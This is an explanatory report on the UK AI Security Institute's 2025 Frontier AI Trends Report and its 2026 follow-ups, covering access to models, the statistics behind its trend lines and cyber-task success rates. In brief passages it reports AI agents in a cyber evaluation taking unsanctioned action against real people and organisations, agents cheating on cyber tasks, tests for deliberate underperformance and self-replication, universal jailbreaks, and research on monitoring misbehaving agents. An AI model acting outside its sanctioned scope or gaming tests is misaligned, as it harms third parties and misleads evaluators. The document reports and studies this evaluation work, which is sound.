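# The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report: what it measured and what it found about the growth of AI capabilities

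## The institute, its report and the headline claims

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests the most advanced AI models for abilities that affect national security and public safety, such as breaking into computer networks or giving expert help with dangerous biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (the Trends Report), published on 18 December 2025, is its first public account of how those abilities have grown over time. The report draws on two years of tests on more than 30 models. AISI concludes that models are improving fast in every field it tests and now outscore human specialists in several of them. Developers' measures against misuse have also improved, but far less evenly.

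### The institute and its access to models

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in February 2025. Beaumont (2025), its director at the end of that year, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the new name signalled "a clearer, more focused remit". The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models, funds outside research and gives away its testing software, which other governments, companies and academics use.

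Developers let the institute test their models under voluntary agreements. The AI Security Institute's blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, shows that by February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release. Late that year it published two such evaluations jointly with its American counterpart, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The institute tests models through an API, which lets it send text to a model on the developer's computers and get text back. It sometimes gets access before the public does, and the version it tests sometimes has different safeguards from the public one. If those safeguards are weaker, a high score shows what the model can do, which may be more than an ordinary customer could get out of it. The institute often cannot retrain a model for a particular task, as a determined attacker with a copy of the model could, and it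 gives this as one reason its results may understate what models can do.

Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how much the institute's testing depends on goodwill. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the American government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico. Anthropic did not supply its Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Henry de Zoete, then the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

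The dispute seems to have eased in October. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirms that the institute is evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He does not list the others, and he concedes that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last. None of this affects the data in the Trends Report, which stop a year earlier. But access matters for any sequel, because a trend line that tracks the best model at each date will misstate the frontier if that model is missing.

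The institute also disclosed a failure of its own in 2026. In an incident report listed in its index between July and September, it described how AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it published an account of the security changes it had since made to its test environment and the work that remained.

### Why it published, and what the report covers

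For its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The AI Security Institute's launch post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that its tests showed AI developing so fast that the public needed data on it too. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) puts transparency and public understanding first among ministers' motives, but also mentions the wish to "highlight the world‑leading technical work" of the institute. The report is therefore partly a showcase, which is no reason to doubt the measurements but may have influenced which of them became headlines.

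The UK government's press release for the launch, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, claims that the UK has for the first time set out an evidence-based view of what the most advanced systems can do. This is a little generous, since the institute had published test results before, including a technical post on several leading models in May 2024. The report added a comparison over time, with many models tested over two years and plotted on the same charts.

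The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The AI Security Institute began work only in November 2023, so it must have tested the oldest models well after their release, but the charts place each model at its release date. The institute names no models or companies, saying that it wants to show broad trends rather than rank products. Outsiders therefore cannot match a point on a chart to a published result for a known model, which is important when interpreting the trend lines drawn from these scores. The institute also withholds details of its most dangerous tasks so that nobody can use them as a guide.

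The institute warns that the report "should not be read as a forecast". On the same pages it hopes to promote a shared understanding of where capabilities "might be heading", and in its launch post it writes that the trends may not continue but that people must take seriously the possibility that they will. These statements are compatible. Still, the government intends to use the report to inform policy, and anyone who bases policy on a trend is assuming something about its future.

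Most of the report concerns dangerous or dual-use skills. It has chapters on cyber skills and on chemistry and biology, and it measures autonomy, or how far a model can do software work or AI research unaided. On loss of control, the institute tests the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, and whether a model can deliberately underperform in a test. Other chapters cover safeguards and models that anyone can download. A chapter on societal impacts reports that larger models shift people's political views more in conversation, and that 33% of 2,028 people in a UK survey had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. It also finds that new software tools increasingly let AI agents take financial actions, such as transferring assets, whereas earlier tools mostly let them read and analyse data.

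### The terms and the kinds of test

The models are large language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. They read and write in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. By itself a language model can only produce output. To act, it needs a scaffold, software that carries out its commands, such as a web search or an instruction to a computer, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. A model working this way is called an agent. Each attempt at a task has a token budget, a cap on how much the model may read and write, and an agent that reaches the cap fails even if its approach was right. A score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget, and the same model may do better with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

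An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same questions the model answers. The institute often reports a model's result relative to this baseline, as the difference between the model's score and the experts' score, divided by the experts' score. On the biology questions the experts scored 38%, so a model that is "60% better" scores about 61%. People who skim the headlines can easily misread this as 98% by adding 60 percentage points to the experts' score.

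The report uses two terms for models that people outside the developer can run themselves. An open-weight model has parameters, the numbers set during training, that anyone can download for free. An open-source model's code and training data are also free to download. Access to the parameters matters most for security, because anyone who has them can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot repair that copy.

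The institute uses several kinds of test, though not every kind in every field:

- Auto-graded task sets, which software marks. They include sets of open-ended science questions and "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.
- Long written tasks. A model writes, for example, a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment, and other language models grade it from 1 to 10. A protocol with a score below 5 lacks at least one essential component.
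- Agent tasks in simulated surroundings, such as a cyber range, a mock computer network that the agent must attack in many steps.
- Expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and try to get past a model's safeguards. Their strongest result is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many kinds of harmful request.
- Human studies. Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, while impact studies measure what a model does to its users, for instance whether they come to depend on it emotionally.

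A good result means something different in each of these. A model that answers hard questions about laboratory work has the knowledge, but only a study with people can show whether a novice gets further with its help. Question sets are much quicker to run than such studies, and most of the report's lines for chemistry and biology come from questions and written protocols.

### The headline claims

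The AI Security Institute gives the following figures for its main findings.

| Field | Claim | Number | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Success rate of the best models on apprentice-level tasks | From under 9% to 50% | Late 2023 to 2025 |
| Cyber | First model to complete any expert-level task (10 or more years of experience) | One model | 2025 |
| Cyber | Length of task, in human working time, that models complete half the time | From under 10 minutes to over an hour; doubling about every 8 months | Early 2023 to mid-2025 |
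| Chemistry and biology | Score on open-ended questions, relative to PhD-level experts | Above the biology experts for the first time in early 2024; now up to 60% better | Early 2024 to 2025 |
| Chemistry and biology | First feasible laboratory protocols | Score of 5 or more out of 10 | Late 2024 |
| Chemistry and biology | Odds that a non-expert writes a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, with a model against the internet alone | 4.7 times higher | No date given |
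| Chemistry and biology | Advice on failed experiments, relative to experts | Above experts for the first time in mid-2024; now almost 90% better | Mid-2024 to 2025 |
| Autonomy | Success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | From under 5% to over 40% | Late 2023 to mid-2025 |
| Autonomy | Success rate on simplified self-replication tasks | From under 5% to over 60% | Early 2023 to summer 2025 |
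| Safeguards | Systems in which testers found a universal jailbreak | Every system tested | Up to December 2025 |
| Safeguards | Expert time needed to find one for biological misuse, in two models released six months apart | From 10 minutes to over 7 hours, about 40 times as long | Models of 2024 to 2025 |
| Open models | Lag behind the best closed models, from external data | 4 to 8 months | 2025 |

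### No second edition by December 2026

At the end of the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute said it aimed "to publish regular editions". On 25 November 2026, the institute's blog index listed the December 2025 launch post but none for a second edition. On 2 December, the banner at the top of its web pages still linked to the 2025 edition.

The institute's 2026 publications were narrower and often more specific. It updated single trends, including the length of cyber tasks (in May) and the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks (in July). It also evaluated the cyber skills of named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The nearest thing to a sequel was *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December, in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on the institute's pre-release tests to examine whether a monitor can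 still catch an agent that misbehaves. They found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Two days earlier, the institute had published its *Technical primer*, an introduction to how companies use AI to build the next generation of AI.

The institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), discuss the same subject in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that AI which improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

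The updates do not extend every trend in the 2025 report. The November index lists no new results for the chemistry and biology tests or the self-replication tasks, so the institute's latest published trends for both end with models released no later than October 2025.

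## How test scores from unnamed models become a trend line

The AI Security Institute made most of its capability charts the same way. It chose a group of models, ran each one ten times on every task, and plotted the model's average score, with an error bar, at its release date. It then drew a line along the highest scores so far and left off the models' names. Each of these choices affects how much a reader can infer from the line's slope.

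### From repeated runs to one score

The institute hand-picked its models, aiming for the frontier models most likely to end up in high-stakes uses and adding open models where they helped show how abilities spread. It warns that some recent models may be missing. The summary charts at the front of the report use only subsets of tasks that the institute regards as representative, and the self-replication line uses 11 of the 20 tests.

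A language model's output is partly random, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The institute therefore repeats each task, usually ten times per model, and records the share of successes. It asked each question about photographs of laboratory work 20 times, and when it compared two scaffolds on cyber tasks, it used 15 runs for one and ten for the other.

The model's score is the average of these success rates over all the tasks. Suppose a set has only five tasks:

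| Task | Successes in 10 runs | Success rate | Distance from the average | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The success rates add up to 2.5, so the average is 0.50. A model that solved every task in half of its runs would have the same average, even though the model in the table reliably solves the easiest task and has little or no success on the hardest. The institute shows some of this detail by drawing separate lines for cyber tasks of different difficulty and software tasks of different length.

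Ten runs are enough for a decent average but often miss rare successes. A model that solves a task one time in twenty will fail all ten runs about 60% of the time, and will then appear on the chart as unable to do the task. This could matter for a dangerous skill, since an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

### What the error bar covers

The error bars in the charts show the standard error, which the institute calculates as the standard deviation of the task success rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks:

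standard error = *s* / √*n*

In the example, the squared distances add up to 0.68. Dividing by four, one less than the number of tasks, gives 0.17, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.41. Dividing 0.41 by the square root of five gives a standard error of about 0.18. (Some software divides by five instead of four at the first step, which gives 0.16. With dozens of tasks the difference disappears.)

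The 0.18 estimates how much the average might have changed if the institute had picked five other tasks of the same kind. In a large sample, the true average lies within one standard error of the measured one about two-thirds of the time, and within two standard errors about 95% of the time, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide as the bars. With only five tasks, that interval is still too narrow, and the usual correction for small samples widens it to the whole scale from 0 to 1.

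Adding tasks reduces the standard error much more than repeating the same ones. With the same spread of success rates, the standard error would be about 0.12 for 11 tasks and about 0.02 for 280 questions, which is roughly the size of the chemistry and biology sets. Luck in the individual runs contributes only about 0.05 in the example, so the standard error would still be about 0.18 if the institute ran each of the five tasks a thousand times.

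The formula assumes that each task is an independent observation, but test writers often produce several tasks on one theme, and a model that can solve one will solve the rest. If 20 tasks were really five groups of four near-copies, the formula would give a standard error of about 0.08 when the correct figure was 0.18. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, found this kind of dependence in tests of how well models resist attacks. Their correction, which groups similar test prompts together, reduced the error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%. Nobody outside the institute can tell how much its own tasks overlap.

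The formula also needs more than one task. Each of the report's three lines for written laboratory protocols follows a single task, so there is no spread between tasks to measure. Any error bars on those lines presumably come from the spread between repeated attempts, but the caption does not explain them.

The standard error leaves out several other sources of error, so a score with a tiny error bar can still be a poor measure of what a model can do. In an AISI experiment, a better scaffold raised one model's cyber score by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a larger computing budget changes both the scores and how fast the frontier seems to move. The software that marks answers makes mistakes, and AISI has developed a separate statistical method to estimate them. The standard error also doesn't account for the choice of models.

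When comparing two models, however, the bars can be too wide. Suppose a second model takes the same five tasks and scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.60. Its standard error is about 0.17, so the two bars overlap almost completely. But the second model did at least as well as the first on every task. The gap between their averages is 0.10, and the standard error of that gap, calculated from the differences on each task, is only 0.03. The institute advises that "small differences between data points should not be over-interpreted", which is sensible for readers who see only the averages, though someone with the results for each task could often draw firmer conclusions.

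### The institute's own statistical work

Seven months before the Trends Report came out, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argued in *HiBayES* that plain averages and standard errors are often too crude for testing AI. All five authors worked at the institute, which lists them as contributors to the Trends Report.

Test results come in layers. Runs belong to tasks, tasks to topics, and topics to wider fields such as coding or reasoning. The conventional approach averages the runs, then treats the averages as a flat list. A hierarchical model estimates all the layers together. It assumes that the success rates within a group come from a common distribution, so results on one topic inform the estimate for a related one. It also pulls an extreme score based on little data towards the group's average. The method is Bayesian, meaning that the analyst states in advance which values are plausible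 and then uses the data to narrow them to a range. The authors recommend it above all for samples of fewer than 20 results per test, which they expect to become common because one agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens.

In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Its estimated success rate was 0.47 on coding and 0.84 on reasoning. A plain average over all the items is about 0.78, close to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning items. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two fields. The Trends Report gives every task in a set equal weight, so its averages have the same weakness of depending partly on the mix of tasks.

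The authors also found that the ordinary standard errors were much narrower than their own intervals, and warned that this leads to overconfidence. Much of that gap arises because they compared bars of one standard error with intervals meant to hold 95% of the probability. The coding items provide enough data for the two methods to agree. A conventional 95% interval would run from about 0.44 to 0.50, and theirs runs from 0.44 to 0.49.

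They also object that averaging over repeats first discards the variation between runs. This affects the Trends Report less than it might seem, because when every task has the same number of runs, luck in the runs also spreads the task averages further apart, so the simple formula already includes it. The objection is stronger where the number of runs differs between tasks, or where tasks come in related groups.

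Luettgau and colleagues tested four models on GAIA, a public set of 165 agent tasks, with ten runs per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, and intermediate success rates were rare. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that did not, and they recommend it for agent tests in general. If the institute's agent tasks behave like GAIA, a score of 50% means that a model reliably solves about half of them, not that it has an even chance on each. A trend line built on such tasks rises mainly because new models solve tasks that earlier models always failed, rather than because models gradually become more reliable.

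The institute has since also questioned the fixed number of runs. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a 2026 post, some combinations of model and task give a precise estimate after a handful of runs while others need many more, so a fixed number wastes effort on the easy cases. Its new tool, optstop, stops testing once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It stops less readily when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a single success may then be what the test is meant to find. In Toby Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, optstop made between 57% and 97% of the planned runs unnecessary in the representative case of 200 items with ten runs each. The institute tried it on public benchmarks of mathematics, science and writing, so the savings on long cyber tasks may be different. Still, the result suggests that ten runs were more than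 enough for many tasks in the Trends Report, and that the institute could have used the extra effort better on other tasks.

The Trends Report is careful by the standards of the field. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes publishing scores with no measure of uncertainty as part of the status quo in AI testing. The institute included error bars on many of its charts and published the formula for calculating them.

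### The best-so-far line

At each date, the line shows the highest score of any tested model released by then, so it can never fall. If four models score 0.30, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.60 in order of release, the line rises from 0.30 to 0.45, stays there when the third model comes out, and then rises to 0.60. This suits a security institute because an attacker will use the best model available.

The drawback is that the highest of several scores is often a lucky one. Suppose ten equally able models are released one after another, each with a true score of 0.50, and each measured score has an independent random error of about 0.05. On average, the line would stand at 0.53 after the second model, 0.56 after the fifth and just under 0.58 after the tenth. The chart would show a slowing rise even though the models had not improved. The effect grows with the number of models, and with 30 the line would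 end at about 0.60. If the institute tested more models per year in 2025 than in 2023, that alone would have made its lines a little steeper.

The real bias is probably smaller, because models tested on the same tasks share much of their error. If the institute happened to choose easy tasks, all ten scores would be too high, which would raise the whole line without changing its shape. Only error specific to each model can produce a false rise. If, for example, four-fifths of the variance in those scores were shared, the line would climb to about 0.53 instead of 0.58. Some model-specific error always remains, because results vary between runs and a particular set of tasks may happen to suit one model better than another.

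A false rise of three or even eight percentage points would make little difference to the largest trends in the report, such as the increase from under 9% to 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks. It matters more for claims about the first model to pass a mark, such as the experts' score. When several models are close to that score, the chance that at least one of them exceeds it by luck is much higher than the chance for any single model, so the trend line tends to cross the mark too early. A lucky score also keeps the line flat until a later model beats it. Short jumps and plateaus are therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up or stalled.

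Each trend line also follows the best models in its own domain. The best model for chemistry at a given date may not be the best for cyber attacks, so the headline figures together may describe a combination of abilities that no single model has.

### Dates on the horizontal axis

The institute plots each model at the date of its first release. Developers often update a model after launch and keep its name, and for some models released before 2025 the institute tested one of these later versions, or checkpoints. The institute says that plotting them at the original release date may make progress look slower than it was.

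Suppose a model released in March 2024 had a true score of 0.20, and an update in November raised it to 0.30. The institute tests the updated model and plots its score at March 2024. If the next model scores 0.50 in March 2025, the chart shows a gain of 0.20 over the year, although the best available score rose by 0.30. The line starts too high, so its slope is too shallow.

The same rule can date a milestone too early. If an updated version of a model was the first to beat the experts, the chart places that event at the original version's release, months before anyone could have used a model that good. The report does not mark which points come from later versions, so a date such as "at the beginning of 2024" is best read as the model's release date, and differences of a few months may not be reliable.

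### What readers lose without the names

The institute says it left out the names because it wants to show broad trends rather than compare products. This is a fair reason, though a limited one. A minister doesn't need to know who made a model to know that some model could do a task by mid-2025, and news coverage would probably have treated a chart with company names as a league table. Commercial relations may also have played a part, since the institute depends on voluntary access, but it does not give that as a reason.

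The AI Security Institute usually names the model when it publishes an evaluation of just one. The Trends Report doesn't name the models it tested, although outsiders would need the names most there, because its main claims compare models over time.

Someone who knows the industry could try to guess the models' names, because the charts show release dates and there are few leading models in any given quarter. In the PDF edition, some charts also distinguish "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before they answer, from the rest. But no outsider can confirm a guess, and even the right name might not identify the version the institute tested.

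Without a list of the models tested, readers cannot tell whether an important one is missing, or whether a jump in a trend line reflects progress across the industry or one company's unusual product. If another laboratory tests a known model and gets a very different result, readers cannot tell which point on the chart it contradicts. The institute shares findings with AI companies, so they may be able to check their own results privately, but this does little to help the public.

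Even if the report named the models, outsiders could not rerun most of the tests, because the question sets and the details of the high-risk tasks are private, and the tested version of a model was not always the public one. The institute has published some of its tools and methods, including Inspect Cyber, a framework for running cyber tests, and a paper on its self-replication tasks. One chart uses SWE-bench, a public set of software problems that anyone can run on any available model. For the other results, outsiders can check the method's arithmetic and build similar tests, but they have to take the scores on trust.

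## Success on cyber tasks from novice to expert level

The institute sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them, and draws a separate trend line for each. The best-known result is at the second level, apprentice, where the best models went from under 9% success in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. At the top level, expert, the Trends Report records only that one model had some success. Within a year, the institute published expert-level success rates of around 70%, though on a different and larger set of tasks.

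### The tasks and their levels

Each task is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must find hidden text, called the flag, on a small, self-contained target. The agent might have to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, break into a website, or get round a faulty cryptographic check. Marking is easy because it only requires checking whether the agent produced the right text.

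However, the flag does not show how the agent got it. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may have come more from a shortcut than from the skill the task was supposed to test.

The table gives the Trends Report glossary's definition of each level. The last column, from AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, shows the number of tasks at each level in a set of 70 that the institute keeps for comparisons with older models.

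| Level | Experience needed | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or none in cybersecurity, but some technical skill | Data analyst, engineer | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | Less skilled hacker for hire, opportunistic criminal | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years, or expertise in one specialism | Ransomware developer, analyst in a security operations centre | 19 |
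| Expert | At least 10 years | Veteran with deep knowledge of several areas of attack and defence | 8 |

The institute does not always follow these definitions. It describes apprentice level as less than one year of experience in the report's box of key milestones, and refers to tasks requiring one year in the introduction to the capabilities chapter. The July 2026 post repeats the glossary's range of one to three years, so the figure in the box is probably a mistake. It makes the progress look greater than it was, because the box compares "<1 year" in 2023 with "10+ years" in 2025.

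AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, is similarly imprecise in claiming that the best models of two years earlier "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". That fits the apprentice results, but models had been averaging above 20% since late 2022 on the non-expert tasks, which are the real beginner level.

### From under 9% to 50%

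According to the PDF edition of the report, the best models scored under 9% on apprentice tasks in late 2023 and just over 10% in early 2024. They passed 20% in the last quarter of 2024 and reached 50% in the third quarter of 2025. The executive summary uses the early 2024 figure as the starting point for this rise, while the cyber chapter uses the late 2023 figure.

If the line was only a little above 20% at the end of 2024, most of the rise came in the following nine months. The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, although a chart of scores can't show what caused the rise.

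The 50% figure is less precise than it looks. If the apprentice set had 25 tasks in 2025, as the comparison set did in 2026, and the model either always solved or always failed each task, the standard error would be about ten percentage points and a 95% interval would run from roughly 30% to 70%. Even 30% is far above the score of late 2023, so there is no serious doubt about the improvement, but the difference between 50% and, say, 45% is too small to mean much.

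The chart shows how often models solve tasks that the institute judged to need no more than a non-expert's skill. It plots no success rate for people, so its title, "AI models perform cyber tasks as well as technical non-experts", is a stronger claim than the data support. A group of real data analysts might do better or worse.

### The first expert-level success

In the second quarter of 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. The report does not give its success rate. If the expert set already consisted of eight tasks, with ten runs each, one success in the 80 attempts would give the model an average of 1.25%, while solving one task every time would give it 12.5%. Either would count as completing "any" expert-level task. Since ten runs per task can easily miss a rare success, an earlier model may also have had some slight ability at this level and scored zero.

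The milestone box gives the finding as "Models started completing expert-level tasks", which could be read as a claim about models in general. The cyber chapter more carefully refers to one model. A first success is still a useful warning, because a security institute wants to know when a kind of attack becomes possible for a model, even if the model fails nearly every time.

### What two weeks of tuning added

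All these scores also depend on the scaffold. To see how much further they could rise, the institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, without changing the model itself. Staff rewrote the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before it starts, and included material from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. They also improved the tool the agent uses to type commands into a computer, and reorganised the agent to handle long tasks better.

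The AI Security Institute reports that the new scaffold's success rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than that of the institute's previous best, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. It also found that its best scaffold could reach 25% success with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed, which is at most about 325,000 tokens given the limit on each run.

The institute gives two slightly different descriptions of the test. The main text reports the gain on the "development set", a collection of tasks for trying out improvements. The chart's caption reports it on the institute's cyber task set and says the tuning was done on a separate development set. If staff measured the gain on the tasks they had used for tuning, some of it may come from fitting the scaffold to those tasks, and the gain would be smaller on new ones. The caption describes the better experiment, and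 in more detail, but a note beside the chart also attributes the 9.8 points to the development set.

In either case this was one model and one round of tuning, which is weak evidence for the institute's heading that better scaffolding "consistently improves performance" on its cyber tests. The result does suggest that someone with two weeks and ordinary access to a model could have got noticeably more out of it than the institute's usual set-up did, and could have reached the same success rate at a much lower cost per attempt. The published scores are therefore better read as what a model achieved with reasonable effort than as the most it could do.

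### Success rates in 2026

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described the best models as completing apprentice tasks "frequently" and expert tasks "occasionally". A month later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, and that no model had completed one before April 2025. Mythos Preview scored above 85% on apprentice tasks, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*.

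The institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed soon afterwards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives four models' expert-level success rates from that evaluation. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes if each model made five attempts at each of 21 tasks, or 105 attempts per model. The last column uses that inferred total.

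| Model | Expert-level success rate | Successes in 105 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 "edged out" Anthropic's Mythos Preview on these tasks. If the inferred total is right, the lead was three successful attempts, far too few to rank the two models. Mythos Preview's score had fallen from 73% to 68.6%, a difference of about five attempts, which new runs or a small change to the task set could explain. The table does show that the two companies' models had reached about the same level within weeks of each other, well ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

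These rates do not continue the Trends Report's line for expert-level tasks, because AISI had changed both the tasks and the test conditions. The Decoder counts 95 tasks in the suite, including advanced ones that AISI built with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. By July, AISI counted 96. Only eight of the 70 tasks in the historical set are at expert level, so if the suite had 21 expert-level tasks in the spring of 2026, at least 13 came from outside that set.

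The April post also changed the token budget, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt on practitioner and expert tasks, 20 times the limit on the two lower levels. A larger budget can considerably affect results on harder tasks. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens in an earlier experiment, models solved about 8% of the tasks only because of the increase. AISI plots the upper two levels on a separate chart that starts with models from August 2025, which is effectively a new series.

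The apprentice results are easier to compare. The April chart for the two lower levels goes back to models from November 2022 and uses a 2.5-million-token limit throughout, although the number of runs drops from ten to five with GPT-5. The Trends Report doesn't give its number of tasks, so outsiders cannot confirm that both sets of results cover the same tasks. If the tasks are at least similar, the best apprentice-level score rose from 50% for models from the third quarter of 2025 to more than 85% in April 2026.

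At that rate, the apprentice tasks will soon do little to tell the best models apart, and the institute has been moving its hardest tests to simulated networks. The most recent of these tests, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), uses a network with no deliberately planted way in.

### Experience as a measure of difficulty

Grading tasks by human experience is useful to a government because a minister who hears that a model can do an apprentice's work has some idea of which criminals might benefit from it and how many people could already do the same work. The order of the levels has also been reasonably accurate for models, which became fairly good at non-expert tasks first, then at apprentice tasks, and only then began to solve expert ones.

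The difficulty levels don't show how many years of human learning a model has caught up on, because models don't move between them at a human pace. Models took about two years to get from 20% on non-expert tasks to 20% on apprentice tasks, a step that takes a person about a year on the job. They then went from a first expert-level success to around 70% in about one year, even if the larger budget accounts for some of that gain.

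Part of the reason is that experience gives a person several things, including a memory for known attacks, familiarity with obscure systems, and judgement about what to try next. A language model gets much of the first two from its training text. Until recently its weaknesses were in other areas, and AISI found that earlier models lost track of where they were in a long task, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly. A task that needs an expert because few people know the relevant trick could be quite easy for a model that has read about it. Another task may need only patience and a clear record of what has already failed.

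AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. Which tasks are hard also varies between models. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. This would be rare if the order of difficulty were the same for every model.

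Expert-level tasks are also much narrower than an expert's work. The glossary defines an expert as someone with deep knowledge of several fields, but each task tests particular skills in isolation. Solving 73% of these tasks doesn't show that a model could do 73% of an expert's job, because much of that job is working out what needs to be done.

The GPT-5.5 results suggest that the years of experience a task requires and the hours it takes measure different things. AISI's suite has six tasks that it estimates would take a human expert at least eight hours. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and solved the sixth on every attempt without the limit. Yet the same model failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks, so most of those failures must have been on tasks that would take a human expert less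 than eight hours.

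## How long a cyber task models can finish, and how fast that length doubles

The institute grades its cyber tasks by the experience they require, and also estimates how long each would take a human expert. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The Trends Report found that the time horizon of the best models doubled roughly every eight months. Two months after publication, the institute's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. By May 2026, the newest models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in the set.

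### From success rates to a time horizon

The method comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted a scale that could compare very weak and very strong models, which a single test cannot do because models soon solve all of it. They timed skilled professionals on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person between one second and 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that suits times differing by large multiples (for 10 and 40 minutes it is 20). They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

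*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task in human time, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

The fitting procedure looks for the values of *h* and β that best match the results. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is 50%, whatever the value of β. For a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1, the curve gives these chances:

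| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%, or *h* divided by 4<sup>1/β</sup>. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon because success falls with length. In the example it is 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. A model with a "one-hour horizon" therefore can't be relied on to complete an hour's work. On the example curve, 99% reliability would limit the model to tasks of about 36 seconds, although METR had too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates with any confidence.

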